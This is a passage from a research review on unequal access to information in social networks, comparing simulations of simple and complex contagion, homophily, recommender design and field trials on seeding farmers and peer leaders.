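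Bartley, Burghardt and Lerman (2024), in *Bias Reduction in Social Networks through Agent-Based Simulations*, also measured what readers saw. They followed 5,599 users in a network of about 173,000 accounts based on Twitter data, and gave a random 5, 15 or 50 percent of accounts a trait, which could stand for an opinion or a demographic group. They compared the trait's share of what users saw with its true share. Two neural network recommenders underrepresented the trait, while a random feed and a feed designed to correct the bias both came close to the true share. These results are averages over all users, so they do not show whether users with the trait saw a more distorted picture than those without it.

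Saeed and colleagues measured the quality of what agents saw, but had no groups to compare. Swift and colleagues came closest to measuring an access gap because they compared reach between groups, but they did so for only one set of contact suggestions and did not include the feedback loop. None of these researchers followed a piece of information through repeated rounds of recommendation and compared how many people in each group received it. In their models, an agent could react to a post or pass it on after seeing it from a single source.

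## Simulations of simple and complex contagion

When people need to hear something from several contacts before they act on it or pass it on, a tie between two groups may not spread it from one to the other. A network of ten people is enough to show this.

Groups A and B have five members each, and everyone knows everyone else in their own group. Two members of A, a1 and a2, are seeds, who start with the information. Everyone else needs two informed contacts to become informed. The other three members of A know both seeds, so all of A is informed after the first round. How far the information spreads in B depends on the ties between the groups.

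| Ties between the groups | Members of B who hear if two contacts are needed | Members of B who hear if one is always enough |
|---|---|---|
| a5–b1 | 0 | 5 |
| a5–b1, a4–b1 | 1 | 5 |
| a5–b1, a4–b1, a3–b2 | 5 | 5 |
| a5–b1, a4–b2, a3–b3 | 0 | 5 |

With a single tie, b1 has only one informed contact, so the information does not spread to B. A second tie to b1 gives b1 another source, and b1 hears, but the other members of B still have b1 as their only informed contact. Adding a tie between a3 and b2 lets b2 hear from both a3 and b1, and the last three members then hear from b1 and b2. The gap in reach falls from 100 percentage points to 80 with the second tie and to zero with the third. Three ties to three different members of B would leave the gap at 100 points, because each of them would have only one source.

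Dividing the seeds equally can also fail. If a1 and b1 are the seeds and no ties connect the groups, nobody else in either group hears the information, because each person knows only one seed. If a5 and b1 know each other, a5 hears from both seeds and the rest of A then hears too, but nobody in B hears except b1. A ends up with five informed people and B with one.

These steps are so abrupt because everyone has the same threshold. Larger simulations allow more variety, and their results depend heavily on how the need for several contacts is defined.

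### Hubs that need more persuading

Wang and colleagues simulated simple and complex contagion on the same artificial networks. Each network grew one person at a time to 5,000 people, 20 percent of them in the minority, and every newcomer formed two ties. In some versions, newcomers chose their contacts at random. In others, they favoured well-connected people, their own group, or both. In two "diversified" versions, the newcomer's second tie went to a contact of the first contact, with some preference for the other group and for people about as well connected as the first contact.

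The information started with ten randomly chosen people. Under simple contagion, it crossed ties within a group with a probability of 0.7 per step. For ties between groups, the probability was also 0.7 in the symmetric version but 0.3 in the asymmetric one. Complex contagion also required that at least 10 percent of a person's contacts already have the information.

Homophily slowed the approach to equal access under both kinds of contagion, and the diversified networks usually reached it soonest. The differences between networks were larger under complex contagion. Wang and colleagues also varied an exponent that sets how strongly newcomers favour popular people. At an exponent of 1, someone with 100 ties is ten times as likely to gain a new one as someone with 10 ties, and at 1.4 about 25 times as likely. Below 1, changing the exponent made little difference to equality. At 1.4, the highest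 value they tried, hubs made access the most equal under simple contagion and the least equal under complex contagion.

They attribute this to hubs acting as pathways under simple contagion but as bottlenecks under complex contagion. Strong hubs also sped up simple contagion and slowed complex contagion. Under complex contagion, information therefore spreads more slowly and less equally in a network with strong hubs, so a job vacancy could close while the gap in access is still wide.

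Under the 10 percent threshold, anyone with ten or fewer contacts needs only one informed contact, exactly as under simple contagion, while a hub with 500 contacts needs 50. The average person in these networks has about four contacts. In a large network grown with an exponent of 1 and two ties per newcomer, about 95 percent of people have ten or fewer, so the threshold makes a difference only for the best-connected 5 percent.

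The simulation therefore compares simple contagion with a process in which ordinary people act on one contact and popular people are hard to persuade. The finding about hubs is convincing for that process, and it may apply to celebrities or managers who wait to see what most of their followers or staff do. It is weak evidence about cases where everyone needs two sources. In those cases, a hub with 500 contacts would be among the first to have two informed contacts, while someone with only one contact would never be informed. Each hub would still count as only one source for everyone else.

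If people strictly needed two informed contacts before they could receive the information, it might also not have spread enough to measure. In the version without favouritism, ten random seeds have about 40 contacts between them, and usually nobody knows two of the seeds, so the information would not spread beyond the seeds. Studying a strict threshold requires seeds that are close together, and their location then largely decides which group hears first.

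### Whom the seeds favour

The position of the seeds also mattered in Wang and colleagues' simulations. They compared runs in which fewer than 30 percent of the seeds belonged to the minority with runs in which more than 70 percent did. With ten seeds, the low setting allows at most two minority seeds. The minority made up 20 percent of the population, so this setting ranges from no minority seeds to a proportional number. The majority led at the start in every network, and the gap then closed.

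In the high setting, the minority gets at least eight of the ten seeds. With eight, 0.8 percent of the minority and 0.05 percent of the majority start with the information, a sixteenfold advantage for the minority. The minority led at the start. With symmetric transmission, its lead shrank to zero. With asymmetric transmission on homophilous networks, the majority overtook it about 40 percent of the way through the spread and stayed ahead until about 70 percent. The minority lost its early lead once the information was circulating in the majority, a larger group whose members mostly told each other.

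With few minority seeds, the same settings produced the most equal access when the minority was smallest, at 5 percent of the population. This is mostly because a fixed number of seeds is a larger share of a smaller group. Two seeds are 0.8 percent of a minority of 250 people but only 0.08 percent of a minority of 2,500.

Wang and colleagues also used the 10 percent threshold to simulate spread on three real networks: followers on the software platform GitHub, co-authors in the computer science database DBLP, and physics papers linked by citations. Equality was much harder to reach under complex contagion and asymmetric transmission. The citation network, which had the strongest homophily, took the longest, and DBLP was the most equal.

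### Reinforcement inside group chats

People often hear the same news from several members of one chat. Laber and colleagues modeled this with hyperedges of two, three or four people, which represent direct messages and small groups. For each hyperedge size, they first set how many hyperedges have each possible number of minority members, so they can make pairs segregated and larger groups mixed, or the reverse. They then assign people to the hyperedges, giving more sociable people a greater chance of getting each place. The main version has 7,500 majority and 2,500 minority members, who each belong to 11 hyperedges on average.

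An uninformed person learns from a hyperedge at a rate that depends on who else in it already knows:

rate = λ_in × *S*^ν_in + λ_out × *O*^ν_out.

Here *S* is the number of informed members from the person's own group and *O* is the number from the other group. The two λ values set how readily information passes within and between groups. The exponents ν set how the effect grows with the number of informed members. Two informed members have twice the effect of one when ν is 1, more than twice when it is above 1, and less than twice when it is below 1.

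The table gives the rates for the four settings that Laber and colleagues used, in hundredths per unit of time. A rate of 1 means an average wait of 100 time units.

| Dynamics | One informed, own group | One informed, other group | Two informed, own group | Two informed, other group | One informed from each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Sublinear | 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 2 |
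| Superlinear | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Asymmetric | 2 | 0.5 | 8 | 0.7 | 2.5 |

Laber and colleagues call the first three dynamics symmetric, because the rates do not depend on which group the informed person belongs to. This symmetry is limited under superlinear dynamics, because informed people reinforce each other only within the same group. As the last column shows, two informed people from the same group count for four, but two from different groups count for only two.

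The researchers ran 1,000 simulations for each combination of network and dynamics, starting from four seeds, three in the majority and one in the minority. They measured the gap mainly by the distance between the two groups' positions in the order in which people heard the information, which can be at most 5,000 in this population. The average distance was about 3,979 on homophilous networks with asymmetric dynamics, close to what it would be if the whole majority heard before anyone in the minority. On neutral networks, where people join hyperedges without regard to group, it was about 2,489 with asymmetric dynamics, while the groups were close to equal with symmetric dynamics. On heterophilous networks, where mixed hyperedges are unusually common, the largest value was about 940, under superlinear dynamics.

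The three symmetric dynamics produced very similar gaps on any given type of network. Reinforcement made the information spread faster but did not much change who heard first. Asymmetric transmission made the gaps larger and longer-lasting. In homophilous networks, the minority's share of informed people did not reach its share of the population until about 90 percent of everyone had heard.

### Where the gaps come from

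The 2,489 figure for neutral networks results from the difference in group size. Members of both groups there have equally many ties, and nobody prefers their own group when forming them, but three-quarters of everyone's contacts belong to the majority. Suppose one randomly chosen contact in a direct message thread knows the news. For a majority member, the average rate is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 0.5, or 1.6 hundredths. For a minority member, it is 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 0.5, or 0.9 hundredths. Even if people in both groups are equally inclined to favour their own, minority members are at a disadvantage because fewer of their contacts belong to their group.

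There is another cause on homophilous networks. Laber and colleagues list the numbers of hyperedges, from which one can calculate how many each person belongs to.

| Type of network | Hyperedges per majority member | Hyperedges per minority member | Who is ahead under symmetric dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homophilous | 12.8 | 5.7 | Majority |
| Neutral | 11.0 | 11.0 | Neither |
| Heterophilous | 9.5 | 15.4 | Minority |

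In the homophilous networks, minority members belong to less than half as many hyperedges as majority members, because replacing mixed hyperedges with single-group ones mostly adds majority-only hyperedges. The effects attributed to homophily are therefore partly effects of the minority having fewer ties. When Laber and colleagues made the groups equal in size, the same degree of homophily left both groups with 11 hyperedges per person, and the gaps almost disappeared. Some inequality remained only under asymmetric dynamics.

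Evidence from physics supports the same conclusion. Zappalà and colleagues simulated simple contagion on co-author networks from 1970 to 2020. In each year, everyone who had heard the information passed it to all their co-authors from that year. When the spread began in 1980, the first 1 percent of scientists to hear included, on average, 25 percent fewer women than expected. To find out why, the researchers reassigned gender in the network in several ways. When they kept the number of women in each year but gave women and men the same distribution of co-authors, the gap disappeared. When they also kept women's smaller number of co-authors, most of the gap returned. Women's late arrival in the field and their small share did not directly cause the gap, though starting later may well have left them with fewer co-authors.

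Extra ties do not bring a group outside information if they only connect its own members. *Minorities in networks and algorithms* (Karimi, Oliveira and Strohmaier, 2022) describes a model in which a minority loses ties under moderate homophily and regains them under very strong homophily. But in a simulation of simple contagion, strong homophily kept each group from hearing what the other knew.

Homophily can also differ between small and large conversations, so Laber and colleagues tested networks in which only the pairs, or only the larger hyperedges, were homophilous. Both versions were less unequal than networks with homophily throughout. Under superlinear dynamics, homophily in the larger hyperedges did more harm because most reinforcement takes place there. Under asymmetric dynamics, homophily in the pairs had the stronger effect.

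### Real networks and uncertain labels

Laber and colleagues repeated the simulations on nine real datasets. Three record who stood near whom in a hospital, a high school and a primary school. Four come from the US Senate and House of Representatives, each divided once by party and once by gender, and each hyperedge joins the sponsors of a bill. The last two record co-authorship in DBLP and in the journals of the American Physical Society (APS). The datasets range from 75 people in the hospital to about 3.4 million in DBLP. The spread on these networks is still simulated, and two members of Congress who sponsor the same bill need not exchange any other information.

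Asymmetric transmission again gave the largest gaps, and they varied most from run to run. The symmetric dynamics mostly gave similar results, except in the high school, where pairs tended to be of one gender while groups of five were mixed. Sublinear dynamics reduced the spread through larger groups, so a greater share went through the segregated pairs and the gap grew. How much an extra informed contact adds to the spread can therefore affect the gap even without a threshold, provided that small and large gatherings have different compositions.

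Both co-author networks showed little inequality, unlike the network that Zappalà and colleagues studied, which was also built from APS data. Laber and colleagues attribute the difference to how they handled scientists with ambiguous names, whom they kept in the network and labelled at random. They say the earlier study excluded these scientists, but it kept them in the network and left them out only of the comparison between women and men. The random labels can therefore explain the difference, since both studies used the full network.

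In Zappalà and colleagues' network, 57 percent of people had no clear gender label, and women were 14 percent of the rest. In Laber and colleagues' APS data, where everyone has a label, women are 34 percent. A difference this large suggests that many ambiguous names received a nearly random label.

An invented example with similar proportions shows the effect. In a field of 1,000 physicists, 140 are women with a reach of 30 percent and 860 are men with a reach of 40 percent. Names identify 60 of the women and 370 of the men, and the other 570 people are labelled by coin toss. The 345 people labelled as women are then the 60 identified women and 285 people from a mostly male pool. Measured reach is 37 percent for the people labelled as women and 39 percent for those labelled as men, a gap of about 2 points instead of the true 10.

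Leaving out ambiguous names may skew the sample, because scientists with recognizable names may not be typical, but it does compare a group of mostly women with a group of mostly men. The studies also differ in how they model the network, since Zappalà and colleagues let co-authorships expire after a year and followed the network as it grew. Running one model on the same network with both sets of labels would show how much of the disagreement each choice explains.

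### Blocking and slowing

Wang and colleagues found that the type of contagion could reverse the effect of hubs on equality, while Laber and colleagues found that reinforcement hardly changed the gap. The findings are compatible because multiple contacts play different roles in the two models. Wang and colleagues use a threshold, which can block information from reaching people with too few informed contacts. In Laber and colleagues' model, one informed contact is always enough eventually, and more contacts only shorten the wait.

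In groups A and B, a5 alone never informs b1 under the threshold of two, but a4 and a5 together inform b1 at once. In Laber and colleagues' model with symmetric dynamics, a5 alone informs b1 after an average of 100 time units. If a4 also writes to b1 directly, the average wait falls to 50 units whatever the exponent, because each direct message thread contains only one informed person until b1 is informed. The exponent changes the wait only if a4, a5 and b1 share a group chat, where the average is 25 units under superlinear dynamics, 50 under linear and 71 under sublinear.

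This also helps explain why the three dynamics gave such similar results. Direct threads account for 45 percent of all places in hyperedges, and in these threads the dynamics are identical. Centola and Macy define a complex contagion as one that requires contact with at least two sources, so all four settings are simple contagions that spread faster in some groups than in others.

Measuring only the order in which people are informed does not capture how reinforcement affects speed. Information spread fastest under superlinear dynamics and slowest under sublinear dynamics. For news that expires, a slower spread in the same order could leave many more people in the disadvantaged group uninformed at the deadline.

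### When one group is harder to convince

A threshold can also produce small gaps if it affects everyone alike. In *Echo chambers and information transmission biases in homophilic and heterophilic networks*, Diaz-Diaz, San Miguel and Meloni (2022) simulated information spreading from one person through networks of 1,000 people, a fifth of them in the minority, and recorded the chance that it would eventually reach a member of each group. Under simple contagion, these chances hardly depended on who started or who received the information. Under a threshold rule, homophily strongly affected how far information spread, but differences between the groups were small unless the network was close to splitting in two.

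The reason is that in most runs with threshold spread, either almost everyone heard or almost nobody did, and both outcomes are equal between groups. The measure also covers only the end of the spread, so it cannot show that one group heard first. Here too the threshold was a share of a person's contacts. A single source could start a cascade only because people with few contacts needed just one of them to have heard.

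Combining the two kinds of contagion produced strong differences. In this hybrid version, members of the group where the information started accepted it from any one contact, while members of the other group accepted it only if a threshold share of their contacts had it. This rule models people who trust news from their own side and are sceptical of news from the other. On homophilous networks, information from the minority almost never reached the majority, but information from the majority reached at least part of the minority. Above a moderate level of homophily, news from the majority spread widely whatever the threshold.

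The imbalance arises because most hubs in a homophilous network belong to the majority. These hubs pass information on readily when the majority is the trusting group and delay it when the majority is the sceptical group. The people who lose out directly are majority members, who miss what the minority knows, and any minority members who would have heard the news through them.

Diaz-Diaz and colleagues summarize how much information stays inside groups as

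echo chamber bias = ½ × (minority to minority + majority to majority − minority to majority − majority to minority),

where each term is a probability of transmission. If information reaches members of its own group 90 percent of the time and members of the other group 40 percent of the time, the bias is 0.5. They found about this value in a highly homophilous network of 1,281 physics papers linked by citations. The model assumes different rules for the two groups, so it was likely to find some difference between them. What it adds is the direction: equal scepticism on both sides does not produce equal losses.

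The hybrid rule is another kind of asymmetric transmission. The three simulation studies agree most clearly that access worsened when ties between groups transmitted less well than ties within them. The effect of a threshold varied much more, depending on the hubs, the seeds and when it was measured.

### Homophily can start a spread and widen a gap

Homophily sometimes helps information to spread at all. In *Diffusion and Contagion in Networks with Heterogeneous Agents and Homophily*, Jackson and López-Pintado (2011) analyse a behaviour that begins with a very small number of people. They give each group a growth factor *x*, which says how strongly the behaviour would grow at the start if the group were on its own. Above 1 it takes off, and below 1 it dies out. If both groups have the same share π of their meetings with their own members, the behaviour spreads when *x*₁*x*₂ is greater than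 1, or otherwise when

π > (1 − *x*₁*x*₂) / (*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 2*x*₁*x*₂).

Suppose the factors are 1.5 in an eager group and 0.2 in a reluctant one. The formula then gives a threshold of 0.7/1.1, or 64 percent of meetings within one's own group. If the share is 60 percent, the eager members meet too many people who will not adopt, and the behaviour disappears. At 70 percent, it becomes established in the eager group and then spreads to the reluctant one. If the groups are equally ready to adopt, homophily does not affect whether a behaviour that starts with a few people spreads.

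The result depends on assuming that some people in each group adopt after meeting a single adopter. The growth factors include only these people, because almost nobody meets two adopters when adopters are very rare. If everyone needed to meet two, both factors would be zero, and a tiny, scattered start would fail at any level of homophily. Adoption spread within group A under such a rule because the two seeds were in the same small circle. In Jackson and López-Pintado's model, people meet at random, so there are no such circles.

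They also leave open how many people in each group eventually adopt, which is what matters for a gap. *How Network Externalities Can Exacerbate Intergroup Inequality* (DiMaggio and Garip, 2011) examines this for practices that become more valuable, or less risky, when a person's contacts have adopted them. For example, there is little reason to get a telephone if none of your friends has one.

DiMaggio and Garip give the example of advanced courses in an American high school. Without the influence of friends, 80 percent of the richest third of students would enrol, 50 percent of the middle third and 20 percent of the poorest. Taking a course with friends makes it easier and more enjoyable. If students chose friends regardless of income, half of everyone's friends would be enrolling and all three groups would benefit about equally. When students choose friends from their own income group,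 more of the benefit goes to those who were already likely to enrol.

Suppose, as an invented example, that each student's chance of enrolling rises by a fifth of the share of their friends who plan to enroll. If friendships are random, all three rates rise by 10 points, to 90, 60 and 30 percent, and the gap between top and bottom stays at 60 points. If 70 percent of friends come from a student's own group and the rest equally from the other two, the top rate rises to 93 percent and the bottom to 27. The gap is 67 points after one round of influence, and later rounds would widen it further.

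DiMaggio and Garip used a model of this kind to simulate the spread of internet use in the United States. When people benefited from their contacts' adoption, more homophily always led to a larger final gap between groups. They also found the expected pattern in migration data from Thai villages. Their simulation uses a real population, so the correlations between traits such as income and education are fixed. *Network Diffusion Under Homophily and Consolidation as a Mechanism for Social Inequality* (Zhao and Garip, 2021) extends the analysis to populations in which these correlations differ. The correlations matter because when income, education and race are correlated, people who prefer friends similar to themselves in one of these traits also become separated by the others.

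The two arguments about homophily can both be true, because one is about whether a group benefits and the other is about the gap between groups. A reluctant group can be better off because homophily helped a practice take hold among eager adopters, yet still end up further behind them than it was at the start. Both arguments are about adopting a practice, not just hearing of it. The distinction is sometimes small for access to information, since people who go online or join a platform receive a great deal of information that others don't.

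### Recommending ties across groups

Wang and colleagues propose that platforms such as LinkedIn suggest contacts in a way that makes access to information more equal. In their simulations, however, raising the share of ties between groups in the diversified networks slowed simple contagion slightly and complex contagion considerably. When a vacancy closes in a week, spreading the news more equally may not benefit either group if few people hear it in time.

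The arrangement of the ties matters as much as their number. Under simple contagion, new ties between groups should be scattered, because each one opens a route to a different part of the network. Under a threshold of two, scattered ties can all fail, as the last row of the first table shows. A platform would then do better to connect several people in one group with the same person in the other, and then to connect that person's friends as well.

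Ordinary friend-of-friend suggestions also tend to widen an existing bridge between groups, unintentionally providing what a threshold requires. Suppose the tie between a5 and b1 is the only link between groups A and B, and everyone in A has the information. Eight unconnected pairs share a contact: b1 with each of the other four members of A, and a5 with each of the other four members of B. If users accept two of these eight suggestions at random, everyone in B gets the information in 57 percent of cases, only b1 does in 21 percent, and nobody in B does in 21 percent. If the platform instead adds two ties at random between the groups, the corresponding figures are 43, 2 and 54 percent.

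The algorithm won't suggest ties between two groups that have none, though. An algorithm designed for complex contagion might therefore need to deliberately introduce members of the two groups first, then make ordinary suggestions around that new tie. Nobody seems to have tested such a design.

Laber and colleagues suggest changing the make-up of conversations instead, for instance by recommending a greater variety of participants for large forums. In their simulations, this worked best under superlinear dynamics, when much of the spread happens in large groups. Under asymmetric dynamics, mixed pairs reduced the gap more than mixed larger groups did. They warn that a change in the wrong place could be ineffective or even harmful. To choose where to intervene, a platform would need to know how a particular kind of information spreads among its users, which may differ between job advertisements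 and health warnings.

### The combination that is still missing

All of these simulations fix the network, or the rule for how it grows, before the information starts to spread. None includes a recommender that responds to what users do. The recommender simulations follow the algorithm through many rounds, but they assume that one source is enough for information to spread to a person.

| Simulation | Recommender that runs repeatedly | Several contacts needed | Compares what groups receive |
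|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | No | Only for people with more than ten contacts | Yes, over time |
| Laber and colleagues | No | No, but more contacts speed up the spread | Yes, by order |
| Diaz-Diaz and colleagues | No | Yes, for people with enough contacts | Yes, at the end |
| Ferrara and colleagues | Yes | No spread simulated | No, creator visibility |
| Akpinar and Fazelpour | Yes | No | Partly, through recommended posts |

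No published study appears to combine a working recommender, complex contagion and a comparison of what each group receives. Karimi and colleagues' review treats recommendation mainly in terms of minorities' visibility, and treats spreading processes separately.

The separate results cannot be added together, because a recommender could help or hinder complex contagion. Friend-of-friend suggestions create tight clusters, where people easily find two informed contacts. If the clusters lie within groups, the group that has the information would become better informed and the other might still receive nothing. The gap could close suddenly, however, if a few suggestions happen to widen a bridge between the groups. A feed can also show a user three friends' posts about the same vacancy, which might meet a threshold, or it can treat the second and third as repetitions and hide them.

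A combined simulation would have to count each user's sources as well as exposures. It would also need realistic thresholds, which have to come from observing people.

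## Field experiments on how information and behaviour spread

Hearing about a vacancy, believing it is genuine, applying for it and telling a friend are separate steps, and a person may need a different number of sources for each. Experiments can vary the number of sources directly, but most record only one or two of these steps, usually whether people act on the information.

### Online communities with assigned contacts

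In *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment*, Centola (2010) recruited 1,528 people from health websites and gave each of them six or eight anonymous "health buddies". He studied registration for an online health forum that only participants could find out about. Whenever someone registered, each of their buddies received an email inviting them to do the same. Buddies had no other way to contact each other.

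Centola ran six trials, each comparing two networks of 98 to 144 people. In one network, a person's buddies were often also buddies with each other. In the other, everyone had the same number of buddies, but random rewiring had removed most of this overlap. One randomly chosen person started the spread in each network. After three weeks, an average of 54 percent of people had registered in the clustered networks and 38 percent in the random ones. Registration also spread more than four times as fast in the clustered networks. Under simple contagion, it should spread faster in the random networks, because many emails in a clustered network go to people who have already had one.

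People were more likely to register after an email from a second buddy than after only one. A third email had a smaller effect, and too few people received more than three to show whether further emails helped. Fewer than 15 percent of people who registered after one email returned to the forum, compared with more than 30 percent after two and 40 percent after three. These return rates are weaker evidence because Centola did not assign the number of emails at random. People who registered after several emails probably joined later, when earlier members had added more to the forum.

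Each network started with one person, so the first people to register must have acted on a single email. A strict threshold of two sources would have stopped every trial at the start. The experiment therefore supports reinforcement, in which more sources make action more likely, but not a fixed threshold that everyone shares. It also cannot separate the effect of more sources from the effect of more emails, because each buddy sent only one.

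Assigning anonymous buddies at random removed homophily from the experiment. Centola's next experiment, *An experimental study of homophily in the adoption of health behavior* (2011), deliberately varied it. It took place in ten separate online communities, with ties arranged by age, gender and body mass index, according to *Diffusing Health Innovations*, a page by his research group, the Network Dynamics Group. The new behaviour was using an online diet diary. Live Science's *Healthy Habits Are Most Contagious Among Similar Friends* reports 710 participants, most of them women.

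Obese participants were more willing to use the diary when their contacts had similar health characteristics, even though this homophily separated them from healthier people, who tend to adopt such tools early. Adoption also rose in the population as a whole, so this result alone doesn't show whether the gap between obese participants and the others narrowed.

### What changes a person's threshold

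Both of Centola's experiments observed each person in only one situation. Lazzaro, Mariani and colleagues (2025), in *What shifts threshold distributions in social contagions?*, asked 399 people what they would do in each of five situations, where none, one, two, three or all four of their peers had adopted a product. Participants earned points worth real money based on their answers.

Each product was an urn of 40 balls. Participants who adopted it drew one ball, which earned 300 points if blue and nothing if orange. Those who declined received 100 points. The researchers varied the share of visible balls that were blue (90 or 50 percent) and the number of balls with hidden colours, which gave seven urns.

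When all the balls were visible, the average threshold among people who would adopt was 0.3 peers for the attractive urn and 1.8 for the unattractive one. Hiding half the balls in the attractive urn raised its average threshold to 1.6 and reduced the share of participants who would adopt with at most one adopting peer from 83 to 36 percent. The same people's behaviour was therefore closer to simple contagion for some products and to complex contagion for others.

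When all of an urn's balls were visible, participants could learn nothing about it from other people's choices. Even so, the average threshold for choosing the unattractive urn of this type was nearly two peers. Some participants may have liked following others for its own sake. The questions may also have encouraged this pattern by presenting the number of adopting peers in increasing order.

Thresholds also differed between people facing the same urn. Men needed 0.22 fewer peers than other participants on average, a small difference compared with the 1.43 peers between attractive and unattractive products. Groups could differ much more if an opportunity is worth less to one of them or harder for its members to judge. For example, a job in another city may be riskier for people with no savings. They might then want to hear from more contacts before applying, in which case equal exposure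 would not lead to equal numbers of applications.

In *Integrating behavioral experimental findings into dynamical models to inform social change interventions*, Tanase, Algesheimer and Mariani (2024) also found large differences between topics. They estimated thresholds from hypothetical choices by 300 people about messaging apps and 296 about energy policies. The share of a person's peers who had adopted could change the decision in 61 percent of person-app pairs, but only 20 percent of person-policy pairs. Most people's support for or opposition to a policy did not depend on their peers.

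Lazzaro and colleagues then ran simulations using the thresholds they had measured. Adding long ties, which connect distant parts of the network, never reduced the spread, and increased it most when thresholds were neither very low nor very high. For the unattractive urns, almost nothing spread with or without long ties. These results support the view that a few people with low thresholds can carry a behaviour across long ties, even if most people need reinforcement.

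### Ties that work in one direction

*Emergent Directedness in Social Contagion* (Tschofenig and Guilbeault, 2025) uses simulations and proofs to show that thresholds can also make two-way ties carry information in only one direction. In the earlier example, everyone in two tightly knit groups of five needed two informed contacts to get the information, and it spread from A to all of B through the ties a5–b1, a4–b1 and a3–b2. If all of B has the information instead, nobody in A gets it, because a3, a4 and a5 each know only one person in B.

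Replacing the tie a3–b2 with a5–b2 lets information cross the bridge in both directions. Then a5 can hear from b1 and b2, a4 can hear from b1 and a5, and the rest of A can hear from a4 and a5. Both arrangements have three ties between the groups, so counting ties would not show that one of them leaves A without B's information.

Tschofenig and Guilbeault simulated contagion on artificial networks, friendship networks from 86 American schools, and the social networks of 43 Indian villages. Spread became more one-sided as the threshold rose, meaning the number of sources a person needs before information spreads to them. The ties joining the most distant parts of a network were the most one-sided. At low thresholds, information tended to flow from well-connected people to those with few ties, but at high thresholds it tended to flow the other way, because well-connected people are more likely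 to have enough informed contacts if everyone needs the same number.

This means one group could regularly receive another's news while its own news fails to spread, even if neither group distrusts the other. The spread was simulated on real networks, so experiments with people would be needed to show how often this happens.

### Choosing whom to train

Three papers each report a field trial in which researchers trained selected people and then looked for effects among the people around them: *Can Network Theory-Based Targeting Increase Technology Adoption?* (Beaman, BenYishay and colleagues, 2021), *Diffusion of Agricultural Information within Social Networks* (Beaman and Dillon, 2017), and *Clinical trial of an AI-augmented intervention for HIV prevention* (Wilder, Onasch-Vera and colleagues, 2020).

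| Trial | Sample | People trained | Outcomes | Main results by group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaman and colleagues | 200 villages in Malawi | Two farmers per village, chosen by one of three network methods or by agricultural officers | Hearing of, knowing how to use and adopting a planting method | No |
| Beaman and Dillon | 52 villages in Mali | Four farmers per village, chosen at random or by one of two network methods | Receiving a calendar about composting, and a quiz score | Yes, women and men |
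| Wilder and colleagues | 713 homeless young people in a large US city | Peer leaders chosen by an algorithm or by number of contacts, with a third group that was only observed | Behaviours that affect the risk of HIV | No |

### Farmers in Malawi

The trained farmers in Malawi learned pit planting, in which farmers sow maize in shallow pits that hold water. It raised their yields by an estimated 44 percent, but only nine of about 4,000 farmers surveyed had used it in the year before the trial.

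Beaman and colleagues chose seed farmers in 50 villages by simulating a threshold of about two informed contacts. This usually selected two well-connected farmers with contacts in common. In another 50 villages, they assumed that one informed contact was enough, which usually selected one well-connected farmer and one nearer the edge of the network. In a third group, they used a cheaper version of the first method, estimating who knew whom from where people lived. In the remaining 50 villages, agricultural officers chose the farmers as they normally would.

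By the third year, someone other than the trained farmers had adopted pit planting in 85 percent of the villages where the trained farmers were selected using the threshold model. The figure was 73 percent for each of the other two network methods and 54 percent where officers selected the farmers. The average adoption rate was 11 percent in the threshold-model villages and 7.5 percent in the officers' villages, a difference that could be due to chance.

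The trial is good evidence that the seeds chosen by the threshold model were more likely to start a spread than those chosen by the officers. It does not clearly show that the threshold model works better than the simple contagion model, because the difference between 85 and 73 percent could be due to chance.

Beaman and colleagues also compared farmers who knew one trained farmer with farmers who knew two. Well-connected farmers differ from others in many ways, so the researchers accounted for how many potential seeds each farmer knew, whether or not they were trained. The second-year results are in the table.

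| Step | Farmers with no connection to a trained farmer | Increase with one trained contact | Increase with two trained contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had heard of pit planting | 28.6% | 3.0 points | 12.4 points |
| Knew how to do it | 9.5% | 2.1 points | 6.8 points |
| Had adopted it | 4.4% | 1.2 points | 3.9 points |

Two trained contacts had a clearly larger effect than one on whether people had heard of the practice. The evidence was weaker for whether they knew how to use it, and the difference in adoption could be due to chance. Simple contagion also predicts that two contacts are better than one, but only complex contagion predicts that two have more than double the effect of one. The estimates for two contacts are three to four times as large as those for one, but they are too imprecise to rule out a doubling. Beaman and colleagues call the results on knowledge suggestive but not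 conclusive.

Surprisingly, even hearing about a method seemed to depend on having two contacts who knew about it. Beaman and colleagues suggest that learning takes effort and can mean admitting ignorance, so farmers may not bother until enough people around them know about the method. They expect simple contagion for information that is easier to interpret, such as whether a firm is hiring.

Their other evidence is that pit planting often failed to start spreading. If one informed contact were enough, their model predicted some adoption by the second year in 85 percent of the villages where officers chose the seeds. If two were needed, it predicted some adoption in fewer than half. The actual figure was 42 percent, which fits the second prediction much better. But a simple contagion could also fail to start in many villages if each contact only occasionally persuaded someone. A lack of conversation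 is probably not the explanation, since about 18 percent of farmers reported talking about pit planting with a given trained farmer each year. Those conversations may not have persuaded anyone, however.

The main results do not compare women with men or poorer farmers with richer ones, but the selection method did affect who received the training. Farmers chosen by where they lived were poorer than those chosen by other methods, because households with many close neighbours tend to have less land.

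### Women farmers in Mali

Women and men in Mali farm separate plots, so both need farming information. Beaman and Dillon trained four farmers per village in composting and gave them wall calendars with instructions to pass on. A code on each calendar showed who had passed it on. About a month later, the researchers recorded who had a calendar and gave farmers a ten-question quiz.

The researchers counted all the men in a household as one group and all the women as another. Excluding the trained farmers, 23 percent of the men's groups and 5 percent of the women's had received a calendar, a female-to-male ratio of 0.22. Women had fewer contacts and were further from the trained farmers, but this explains only part of the gap. Among those who knew a trained farmer directly, 40 percent of men and 13 percent of women received a calendar, a ratio of about one-third.

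The distribution of the calendars showed whom people chose to tell. Each village had only 12 to give away, and about two went to women. Knowledge can spread without limit, and the gender gap in knowledge was smaller, with men scoring about 20 percent higher than women. Some of that gap may have existed before the training.

The trial compared three ways of choosing whom to train. In 23 villages the choice was random, in 15 it favoured farmers with the most contacts, and in 14 it favoured households that lay on many of the shortest routes between others. Average knowledge was about the same under all three, but the gap between women and men was largest under the shortest-routes method. It was 10 percent larger than under random choice, though a difference of this size would arise by chance about one time in ten. The difference from the most-contacts method was much clearer.

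The method based on contacts chose two households from the women's network and two from the men's, while the method based on shortest routes used a single combined network. Reserving places for households well connected among women may explain part of the difference. Men with few contacts also seemed to learn less when the researchers used shortest routes, so the loss probably affected people at the edge of the network more generally.

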